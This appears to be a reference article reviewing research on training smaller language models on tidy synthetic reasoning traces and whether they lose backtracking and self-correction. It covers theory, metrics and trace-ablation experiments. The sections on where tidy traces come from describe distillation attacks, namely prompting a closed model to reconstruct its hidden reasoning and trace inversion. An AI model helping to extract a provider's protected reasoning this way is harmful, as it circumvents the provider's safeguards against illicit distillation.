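# Loss of backtracking and self-correction in models distilled from tidy synthetic reasoning traces

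## Reasoning traces, distillation, and where tidy traces come from

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and recent models write at length before they answer. This working text is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that in the trace the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and gives up on paths that fail. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model learned through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to recognise its mistakes and to change approach when the current one was not working.

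Smaller models often learn to reason through distillation, in which a developer trains a less capable model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects questions, attaches a trace and an answer to each, and adjusts the student until it gives that text a high probability. For a question x and a target text y (the trace followed by the answer), training minimises

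loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where each term is large if the student gave the next token a low probability. The formula has no term for whether a step is correct, or for whether a writer who did not know the answer would have had any reason to take it. The student also never sees the answer in its prompt; it sees the question and the trace so far, and learns to continue in the same manner. If the traces contain doubts, checks and abandoned attempts, the student has examples to imitate. If they run straight to the answer, it has none. Whether it then loses the ability to notice and repair its own mistakes is a question on which the experiments disagree.

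### One puzzle, two traces

Take the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, and make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once.

A model that does not know the solution will probably start with 8 × 3, which is already 24. It then has to use the remaining 3 and 8 without changing the total, but it can't combine them into a 0 to add or a 1 to multiply by, so it goes back to the start. It might add everything (22) or try 8 × 8 ÷ 3 + 3 (24⅓). With luck, it notices that 8 ÷ 1/3 is 24 and then tries to make 1/3 from 3, 3 and 8.

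The tidy trace for making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 has three correct lines: 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, then 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24. But the puzzle allows fourteen first moves (four with the two 3s, four with the two 8s, and six with one of each), and only 8 ÷ 3 leads to 24. That move produces an ugly fraction, and a solver who didn't already know the solution would have no reason to choose it.

Fine-tuning on the tidy version makes the student model more likely to write "8 ÷ 3" after this question, which is the right first move for this puzzle. To solve 1, 5, 5 and 5 (the solution is 5 × (5 − 1/5)), the model would have to find the first move itself and recover from any wrong ones, but the tidy version has only trained it to state the right move.

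An intermediate version matters for some of the later evidence. A trace could open with "24 is 8 divided by a third, so I need a third from 3, 3 and 8" and go on from there. It contains no dead end, meaning an approach the writer tries and then abandons, but a solver who didn't know the answer could still have written it. A writer can therefore leave out failed attempts without using the answer to choose the steps, though the two usually go together.

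### Why closed models show only answers and summaries

Companies do not release the original reasoning traces of the strongest commercial models, so outsiders cannot train on them. In 2024, OpenAI explained that raw traces help in monitoring a model only if the developer leaves them unaltered, without training them to please users or comply with content policy, and that it did not want to show the public such unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Users of o1 saw a model-written summary instead. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the API still does not return reasoning tokens, though customers pay for them.

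Anthropic does much the same. Its interface returns either a summary written by a separate model or, by default on its recent models, an empty field. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts its traces to prevent illicit distillation.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) report that the median summary from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, is about 592 tokens long, and that the hidden trace is typically about four times as long.

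Several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, expose their reasoning traces, including DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the raw text to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal private instructions. Developers can therefore get original traces from open-weight models, but not from the best closed teachers.

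### Three sources of tidy text

The oldest source of tidy traces is a model that explains an answer it has already seen. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on its own short explanations, or rationales, that ended in the right answer. The training loop stalled on problems the model could not solve, because failures gave it nothing to train on. For these problems, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked again. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The model writes that the answer should be the place where groceries sit before checkout, and picks the cart. The researchers removed the hint before training, so the text read as though the model had reached the answer unaided.

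With this method, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. The hint probably did little harm in 2022, because rationales of that kind were two or three sentences long and had no dead ends to lose. A modern trace of several thousand tokens has many dead ends that could be lost.

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a larger scale in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. To train a small model to predict the products of chemical reactions, they gave Kimi K3 40,000 reactions with their recorded products and asked it to explain each in 150 to 300 words, under five headings such as reaction type and mechanism. The small model then trained on these explanations as if they were reasoning towards an unknown product. The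 first line of the sample they print states that an amide bond forms, before any discussion of which groups could react. The sample also names the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that attacks, and this error went into the training data. Kimi K3 is open, so they could have used its own reasoning traces, but they wanted concise text in a fixed format.

The motive is plainer with closed models, which hide their reasoning. In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of harvesting Claude's outputs through fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and reported that some of the prompts, without saying how many, asked Claude to "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning behind a completed response" and to write it out step by step. It also alleged that Moonshot AI had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. These are one company's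 accusations against its competitors, and they rest largely on account metadata that outsiders cannot inspect. The request itself is ordinary, though, and others make it openly. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a second model write a staged, first-person rationale from a question and a closed model's final answer. They describe the result as a proxy and do not claim that it matches the hidden reasoning.

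A second source is trace inversion, which trains a model to reconstruct traces instead of prompting one for them. Zhang and colleagues used real traces from an open model to train another model to produce the trace from the question, the answer and, in one version, a summary. They could then apply it to the outputs of a model that shows no trace. A model they only prompted for a trace wrote about 1,000 tokens, while the trained inversion models wrote between 5,000 and 6,000, much closer to the 6,130 average of DeepSeek-R1's originals. Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe inverted traces as typically clean forward reasoning, without the backtracking and dead ends of the originals, and they attribute some of their students' good scores to that cleanness.

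The third kind of tidy trace comes from shortening a genuine one. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, list several methods. One trains the model to behave as if it always had an instruction to be concise, which removes 57–59% of the tokens on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Another puts several questions into one prompt and fine-tunes on the shorter traces that result, for a reduction of 30–60%. Shortened traces come from a better source than reconstructed ones because whoever wrote the original did not have the answer, and a good shortened version can keep the reason for each step. Whether it also keeps the expressions of doubt depends on who or what shortens it. Kim and colleagues argue that compression should discard uninformative text and keep the expressions of uncertainty, but this is hard to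 do.

### Backtracking, verification, self-correction and expressed uncertainty

Papers on this subject tend to treat several different habits as one, and the puzzle helps to distinguish them. Backtracking is returning to an earlier point in the reasoning and taking another path, as the searching trace does after 8 × 3. This step doesn't correct an error, because 8 × 3 is 24, but the trace turns back because that path did not lead to a solution.

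Self-correction means that a model finds and fixes an actual error without any outside hint about where it is. For example, a model corrects itself if it writes 3 − 8/3 = 2/3, later rechecks the subtraction, and changes the result to 1/3. Verification is only the checking, whether or not the step is wrong, so even a perfectly tidy trace can end with it.

Expressed uncertainty is wording that states doubt about the reasoning so far, such as "maybe fractions would help". Kim and colleagues call it epistemic verbalization. The term comes from an earlier paper by largely the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), which treats such wording as part of a model's reasoning ability rather than decoration. Kim and colleagues also find that a model expresses far less uncertainty when it is given the full solution.

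The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the contrast between searching and tidy text. In a short chain of thought, as the survey defines it, each step leads only to the next and no step recurs. A long chain may have more steps, branch from one step into several, and return to an earlier step. The survey divides this return into feedback, which judges a step, and refinement, which changes it. These correspond roughly to verification and correction. Length alone is a poor guide to whether a trace is searching or tidy, because a reconstruction can run to 5,000 tokens without branching.

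The most common way to measure these habits is to count phrases. Aneesh and colleagues tracked backtracking with a list of expressions, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively", which they fixed before running any comparisons. They reported occurrences per 1,000 tokens and the share of traces containing at least one. Kim and colleagues count ten words as signs of uncertainty: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". Both lists include "wait" and "alternatively", which the first paper treats as evidence of backtracking and the second as evidence of uncertainty.

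To choose their ten words, Kim and colleagues collected 9,600 traces from eight models in four families and had GPT-5 extract every passage expressing doubt, along with the short phrase that signalled it. This produced over 99,000 pairs, and the ten words consistently ranked near the top for each family.

Counting phrases can overstate how much a model backtracks. In the inverted trace that Zhang and colleagues print as their example, the model already has a solution to a vector problem when it writes "Wait, let me check if there are other possibilities". It considers the signs, finds nothing wrong and keeps its answer. The phrase lists would count this as backtracking or doubt, but it is at most verification, written by a model that had the answer from the start. A student can learn to write "wait" without learning to backtrack. Aneesh and colleagues saw something similar when they told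 their student to consider alternatives. Its backtracking phrases rose about 2.4-fold, from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not improve. They call the count a surface measure and use it only to compare conditions.

The count can also be too low. "8 × 3 is 24, but that strands a 3 and an 8. Back to the start: 8 ÷ 3" is a real backtrack but contains none of the ten words. Kim and colleagues' list leaves out "let me verify", "make sure" and "I think", the last of which made up 13% of the signals GPT-5 found in the DeepSeek models. They estimate that the ten words cover 75–93% of the occurrences of the most common phrases, depending on the model family, but this figure excludes rarer wordings. The Qwen3 models tend to use "maybe" and the OLMo model "perhaps", so a list based on one family may undercount another. Totals per response also fall when traces get shorter, even if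 the rate per 1,000 tokens stays the same.

The alternative is to have another model read the trace and judge what each passage does. A judge can detect doubt expressed in words that aren't on any list, and it can in principle tell a "wait" that changes course from one that changes nothing. But it costs more to run, and its verdicts are also the output of a language model. Kim and colleagues used a judge to check their word counts and got a closely similar distribution. This is decent support for using the ten words to measure expressed uncertainty in mathematics, but weaker support for using them to measure backtracking. The judge was used to detect doubt, and a model can backtrack without expressing any, as when it simply writes "back to the start".

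## Why training on error-free reasoning could remove self-correction

Much of the theory behind the worry about tidy traces predates reasoning models and comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's traces is a form of imitation learning in which each action is the choice of the next token.

### Compounding error

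A student that copies an expert learns what to do in the situations the expert gets into. If the expert always drives in the middle of the lane, the recordings never include a car steering back from the verge, and the student's first swerve takes it somewhere it has no example of. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

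J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, T is the number of steps, and ε is the student's error rate in the situations that the teacher's runs contain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square as an inability to get back on track: the student has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil every step that remains. Suppose a student errs on 2% of steps over a run of 50. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it loses one step on average. If its first mistake leaves it lost for good, it loses about 19.

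In a reasoning trace, the final answer usually matters more than the number of bad steps. If any uncorrected error spoils the answer, a student that makes errors on 2% of steps completes a 50-step trace correctly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it repairs 70% of its errors, the effective error rate drops to 0.6% and the probability of success rises to 0.994⁵⁰, or about 74%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task can be before the probability of success falls below 50%. The limit is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step and about 115 at 99.4%.

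This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that repairs add no overhead. It also assumes that the student never mistakes a correct step for an error, which is optimistic. If checking leads the student to abandon one correct step in a hundred, success falls from 74% to 45%, and at one in seventy, checking no longer improves success.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether error rates stay constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether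 they had added the new number correctly. An estimate of 36% would therefore be too high for these models.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They might have a trained habit of repairing mistakes, or they might have avoided the problem by ignoring their earlier answers. They worked out each turn afresh without referring to those answers, and deleting the history helped the other models too.

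Errors do not have to compound, though. Foster, Block and Misra prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the gap between student and teacher need not grow with length if the student can represent the teacher's behaviour and training uses the logarithmic loss, as supervised fine-tuning does. The sum of this loss over a trace measures the probability the student assigns to the whole trace. With enough examples, the student's whole traces come to resemble the teacher's, and its average score approaches the teacher's regardless of length. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the proof, and those with generated text mostly did.

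*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the student can represent the teacher, and finds that error can again grow with sequence length. It suggests this may happen when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. This is a worst-case result, but models distilled from reasoning traces are usually small students of large teachers.

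This alone does not distinguish tidy traces from original ones, because a student trained on either has not seen its own mistakes. Original traces do, however, show the teacher's mistakes and how it recovered from them. Ross and colleagues show that if the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra cost can drop from T²ε to a small multiple of Tε, but only if the student's error rate is low in the situations its own actions lead to. Their method, DAgger, therefore lets the student act and asks the teacher what it would have done at each point. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same problem in language models, where the student learns in contexts that the teacher often encounters. Original traces partly remedy this because they include some wrong turns.

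Training on mistakes may help even when the model didn't make them itself. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into training solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. In models with just 124 million parameters, accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 94% when wrong steps were inserted at a rate of 50%, compared with 78% after training on correct solutions only.

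### The informed teacher

Compounding error starts when the student fails to copy the teacher, but perfect copying can also fail if the teacher acts on information the student lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020).

In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The teacher sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal, so it never backtracks. The student's best plan does include backtracking: pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. Given only what the student can see, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so a student that imitates it perfectly chooses left or right at random at every step.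 With ten squares on each side and a view of one square, that student needs 81 steps on average to see an end of the corridor, while a student that keeps to one direction needs nine.

Weihs and colleagues prove the general rule. Where the student sees o, imitation teaches it the policy

π(o) = E[ π_teacher(S) | the student sees o ]

which is the average of the teacher's choices over all the situations S that look like o to the student.

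Suppose a problem has four methods that seem equally likely to work, but only one does. A teacher that has seen the solution goes straight to the right one. A student that imitates the teacher but can't tell the methods apart picks one at random and succeeds 25% of the time. A student that has learned to try a method, check it, and move on if it fails will succeed after 2.5 attempts on average, if its check is reliable. If the check accepts 30% of failed methods but never rejects the right one, the student still succeeds 63% of the time.

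A mathematics problem differs from the corridor in one important way. The question determines the answer, so a student with unlimited computation could work out the right method before writing a word. Actual students can't do this on hard problems. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) therefore treats the solution as unknown to a student that can neither see it nor derive it. The paper is about self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the solution, in its prompt. Averaged over the solutions the teacher might be looking at, the divergence between teacher and student at each token is

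KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(Yₜ; R | X, Y₁ … Yₜ₋₁)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and training can bring this first term to zero. The second term is the mutual information between the next token Yₜ and the solution R, given the question X and the text so far. It measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the solution, which only the teacher is given, so training the student cannot reduce it. If the student can derive the method for itself, this term is close to zero, so by this argument there should be little harm on problems that are easy for the student.

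*PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the task is to write a string of identical bits. The student starts out choosing each bit at random, with equal odds of 0 and 1. The teacher is given a random bit that is hidden from the student and writes it at every position, so it always succeeds. Averaged over the two values of the hidden bit, the teacher's training signal at each position of the student's own string also gives equal odds of 0 and 1, so the student learns nothing.

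Fine-tuning on the teacher's finished strings would work well here, because the first bit would show the student which value to copy. A written trace reveals the hidden information as it goes along, so in a tidy trace the gap is concentrated at the points where the writer chooses a direction, such as the 8 ÷ 3 that opens the tidy solution to the 24 puzzle.

But after a wrong choice, the written trace misleads the student. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how a sequence model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task when the experts it learned from acted on information it couldn't see. In the example with four methods, the chosen method works in every training trace. A student that has picked one at random will therefore continue as if an informed writer had picked it, and its training gives it no reason to check. The problem becomes negligible if later observations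 are informative enough. An absurd intermediate result might be enough, provided the student has learned to treat it as a bad sign.

Experiments on self-distillation confirm that the hidden information matters in practice. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model continuing from failed partial attempts reached a correct answer 37% of the time unaided and 77% with the solution in its prompt. With an unrelated solution, the rate was 32%, so the advantage came from the solution's content. The final answer alone gave 61%, and the written reasoning without the answer gave 51%.

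A student model doesn't have the solution its teacher saw, but it can learn to write as if it did. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only the question still referred to "the given solution". *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, concludes that the information given to a teacher is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. By that standard, a teacher that sees a full worked solution is worse than one that gets a hint.

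### Solutions that leave out the search

Nobody has to slip the writer an answer for this problem to arise. Anyone who writes up a solution after finding it already knows where it leads. Xiang and colleagues argue that published solutions to hard problems are not a record of how people found them, and they represent the real process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, the z's are thoughts that never reach the page, the s's are the written steps and a is the answer. They call the missing part Meta-CoT, after the usual abbreviation for chain of thought. A model trained on textbook solutions sees only the s's.

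Xiang and colleagues use the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns around one point of a set until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, and a reader can't see why until the line's movement is analysed. Most contestants tried other tools, such as convex hulls, that led nowhere. Xiang and colleagues note that the solution is widely available online, with hardly any discussion of why those approaches fail.

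They accept that a textbook solution to a simple problem does show how to find the answer. Training on solutions alone should therefore do little harm on easy problems and more on hard ones. They review an experiment by Lehnert and colleagues that fits this prediction. Some models learned to write only the route through a maze, and others learned to write out a search first. The two groups did about equally well on small mazes, but the models that searched did increasingly better than the others as the mazes grew. Writing out a search also gives a model more room to compute before it commits to a route, so the gain may not all come from seeing dead ends.

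Xiang and colleagues' own experiment, which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on sequences of wrong solutions followed by a right one, was less encouraging. The model learned to revise more on harder problems, writing an average of 2.45 solutions at the easiest level and 5.84 at the hardest, but the best run improved on the original model by only 2%. They attribute this to the small training set and a mismatch with the model's earlier reinforcement learning.

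### Silent divergence

Even a student model that knows how to backtrack needs a trigger to do it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* distinguishes two kinds of correction by what triggers them. In reactive correction, the model responds to an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a negative length. In proactive correction, the model rechecks an earlier step even though no error is visible. If wrong reasoning stays coherent from one line to the next, a model that can only correct reactively gets no trigger. The paper calls this silent divergence and describes it as the main way standard language models fail.

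To measure "reasoning collapse", the researchers sampled 4,800 responses per model from standard Qwen models on competition problems and MATH-500, then used GPT-5 to check the incorrect ones for it. Collapse appeared in 58.4% of the incorrect responses overall, and in 50–83% depending on the model and test. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share of those errors that involved collapse stayed about the same.

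However, these rates are a poor measure of silent divergence, because GPT-5 was checking for repetition, endless loops, changes of topic, invented facts and incoherence, most of which are easy to see in the text. In a failed trace printed in the paper, the model is still writing at step 245 that it lacks a quantity and needs another approach. It states this problem many times but never takes another approach.

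The counts of successful corrections are more useful. GPT-5 flagged traces in which a model took a wrong path, recognised the error, changed course and reached the right answer, then classified what triggered each correction. In a separate sample of 80 responses per reasoning model, GPT-5 looked at doubts expressed without a visible error and judged whether the model was on a wrong path at the time. Precision is the share of these doubts that were justified.

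| Model | Reactive corrections | Proactive corrections | Precision of proactive doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 (35.0%) | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 (30.7%) | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 (23.7%) | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 (22.2%) | 15.8% |
| Six standard models (range) | 8–35 | 0–9 | – |

The standard models corrected themselves between 10 and 44 times each in 4,800 responses, and the reasoning models did so between 622 and 755 times. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 35 for the standard models, which leaves out the proactive cases.) Proactive and reactive correction are both rare in the standard models, and reactive correction accounts for most of the difference between the groups. Silent divergence doesn't explain why reasoning models are much better at repairing visible errors. The count also favours stronger models,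 because it includes only traces that ended in the right answer.

Precision averaged 24.4%, so about three in four doubts concerned correct reasoning. The paper argues that a noisy signal is more useful than a precise one that never fires. That is reasonable if the model rechecks a correct step and keeps it, since the false alarm only uses extra tokens. It is less reasonable if the model abandons the step, because losing a few correct steps can cancel the benefit of fixing many wrong ones. The figure also needs a baseline, because if a quarter of randomly chosen points in these traces lay on a wrong path, 24% precision would be no better than chance.

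The paper also offers a proof that occasional doubt is enough for a model to settle on an answer:

E[τ] ≤ (E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ)

H₀ is the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and η is the target level. τ is the number of steps needed to reach that target, and E denotes an average. ρ is the minimum probability that the model expresses doubt at any step before then, and δ is the minimum amount by which each expression of doubt reduces the uncertainty. If there are four equally likely answers (2 bits of entropy), the target is 0.2 bits, and the model expresses doubt at one step in fifty, reducing its uncertainty by 0.1 bits each time, it reaches the target within 900 steps on average. If a student has learned never to express doubt, ρ is zero and the bound gives no finite limit on the average number of steps.

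The proof relies mostly on the assumption that each expression of doubt removes at least δ of the model's uncertainty, as long as the model is still uncertain enough. The paper doesn't derive δ. The proof also assumes that uncertainty never rises between these expressions. The same proof would work for "therefore" instead of "wait" if "therefore" were assumed to reduce uncertainty in the same way. And since the paper defines uncertainty, H, through the model's own predictions, H could fall to zero while the model becomes certain of a wrong answer.

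Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether doubt is informative. The paper reports gains from inserting doubts into failed traces and losses from training doubt away. It also tracks how strongly the internal states of two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base relate to the correct answer during one competition problem. Both versions went wrong at first. In the base model, the relation soon fell to near zero. In a version fine-tuned on traces full of doubt, the relation held up and the model recovered. A "Hmm" with no evaluation attached did not strengthen the relation. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the evaluation is useful rather than the word itself.

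The argument applies mainly to models that reason without outside help. According to the paper, a model with tools depends less on doubt, because a tool call that returns a contradictory result reveals an error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

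## Experiments that delete, shuffle or falsify steps in the training traces

If a student model needs dead ends and checks in its training text, removing them from good traces should hurt it more than damaging something else. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They altered one set of traces in about a dozen ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version.

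### Altering 4,618 traces

Li and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, as the teacher and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, as the student. They selected 4,618 teacher responses that reached the right answer to competition mathematics problems. Each response contains a reasoning trace followed by a solution with a step-by-step explanation.

Three types of experiment altered the content of the traces. One replaced the original traces with the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers. Another replaced a share of the digits with random ones, producing statements like "1+1=3". The third used GPT-4o-mini to find phrases such as "wait", "but" and "let me verify", then removed them.

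To alter the structure, the researchers first had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct split each trace into steps at each instance of backtracking, self-checking, reflection or other break from linear reasoning. They then deleted, shuffled or replaced a third, two-thirds or all of the steps, leaving the written-up solution unchanged. The replacement steps came from traces on other problems, an edit they call insertion.

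| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 (printed as 56.7) |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All reasoning phrases removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

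The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, the figure given elsewhere in the paper. Training on fully shuffled traces looks slightly worse than no training if the baseline is 56.7, and slightly better if it is 54.2.

Of the alterations, deleting every step comes closest to training on tidy traces, because it leaves only the solution that QwQ wrote up after reaching the answer. A student trained on these solutions scored almost five points lower than it did with no training. Its answers contained almost no phrases like "wait" and ran to about 500 or 600 tokens, compared with 3,551 to 13,088, depending on the test, after training on intact traces.

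The short solutions in NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of competition problems, did even more damage, with an average of 43.8. Li and colleagues print one of these solutions, to a problem asking how many integers make a logarithmic expression real. The writer derives that the integer must be above 1,000 and then that it must be at most 100, notes the contradiction, and drops the first condition. This gives 100, but the right answer is 901. If much of the training text is like this, some of the damage came from bad solutions rather than the lack of a search.

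### More "wait", but not more right answers

The student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted learned to write like a reasoning model. Li and colleagues report that it used reasoning phrases 45 times as often as the untrained student and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was only 53.5%. The two multiples don't match the paper's appendix, where the untrained student uses at most 0.01 reasoning phrases per answer and the trained student uses between 20 and 90, in answers three to eight times as long. The trained student solved three more of the 30 AIME problems than the untrained student and five fewer of the 40 AMC problems, and its other two scores barely changed.

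On all four tests, this student used more reasoning phrases per 1,000 tokens than the one trained on intact traces (13.2 versus 10.9 on AIME). A researcher who only counted phrases would have concluded that deleting steps had taught it to backtrack more.

After training on shuffled steps, the student began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It was probably imitating its training data accurately. The traces had been cut into steps where the reasoning turned back or checked itself, so many steps must have opened with such a word, and shuffling often moved one of them to the front. After training on inserted steps, the student would announce a "Case 2" without a Case 1, or propose a different approach without having tried one.

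### "Structure, not content"

Li and colleagues subtitled their paper "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The table partly supports this, since shuffling all the steps lowered the student's score by ten points and training on wrong answers lowered it by three. But the difference depends on how many steps are altered. When they altered only a third, the student scored 62.3 after deletion or shuffling and 63.7 after insertion, about the same as after training on wrong answers.

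Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points on the average, so three problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers. Removing a fifth of the reasoning phrases gave 62.3, removing half gave 65.9, and removing all of them gave 63.0. There is no obvious reason why removing half should work better than removing a fifth, so gaps of about three points may also be noise. The larger structural effects are harder to dismiss. With fully shuffled traces, the student solved 37 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

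The student also needs some correct content, as the collapse to 2.7% shows. The result for 70% of digits makes sense because, after random replacement, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the remaining 70% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that picks the most likely digit will therefore still pick the right one. When every digit is random, each has a 10% chance of appearing, so the traces teach nothing about arithmetic. The student may therefore tolerate bad content only as long as it can still infer the correct content from the traces.

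*EPiC* (Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit to how much of a trace's wording can be corrupted. The experiment kept markers such as "wait" and "hmm" in place and replaced the text between them with random sentences from Wikipedia. Replacing the text throughout whole traces severely damaged the performance of the student, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Replacing it only in the middle half lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 90.2% to 89.4%. Keeping the markers is therefore not enough, though nonsense in the middle of a trace apparently does little harm if the beginning and end make sense.

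The larger problem with the slogan is that "structure" covers several things. Li and colleagues define it as reflection, checking and backtracking across steps that together form a coherent chain. Shuffling keeps the backtracking but destroys the coherence, because "that didn't work" may now come before the attempt it refers to. Insertion does the same and also adds irrelevant material. Deletion removes dead ends, but it also removes useful reasoning, leaves gaps and shortens the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge the change in length and designed insertion partly to rule it out as an explanation. None of their versions is a coherent trace with only the dead ends removed, so the experiments can't show how much the dead ends contribute.

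There is good evidence that incoherence does harm by itself. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained small models to operate websites, using a stronger model's actions and the reasoning before each one. The student completed 41.5% of tasks after training on the full reasoning and 33.6% after training on none. Training on reasoning that stopped mid-thought gave worse results than training on no reasoning, even though it kept more of the original text. The student completed 31.0% of tasks when each passage was cut off at 500 characters, about half the average length, and 26.8% when the cutoff was 250 characters.

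Jia and colleagues also deleted a random half of the paragraphs from each trace. On one dataset, this lowered the MATH-500 score only from 90.2% to 88.0%. On another, which mixed subjects and teachers, the score fell from 87.0% to 58.2%, far below the untrained student's 82.6%. Yet the student's answers contained slightly more words like "wait" than before. Li and colleagues used a single set of traces, so their numbers might have been quite different with another set.

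The order of steps seems to matter more when a model is learning to write a trace than when it is using one to answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a finished trace, just before the model gives its answer, lowers the score by less than half a point. A finished trace already contains all the results, whereas a student writing its own trace has to produce each step from the ones before it.

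*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a result that doesn't fit easily with these findings. It describes models trained on a planning task with traces that belonged to other problems. Swapping a few traces lowered accuracy, but with more swapping it rose again, and with every trace swapped it matched or exceeded normal training. The paper concludes that consistency matters and correct meaning does not. Li and colleagues' scores, by contrast, kept falling as they inserted more steps. However, a swapped trace is still one continuous piece of reasoning, whereas full insertion produces a patchwork of steps. A model might also learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, which it can't safely do if they are sometimes useful.

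Li and colleagues dropped the subtitle when they published their paper in November 2025 as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. In the new abstract, they call structure "critical" only for this kind of fine-tuning on little data. They also state that they did a single training run and that their conclusions may not apply to large-scale distillation.

### Journey learning

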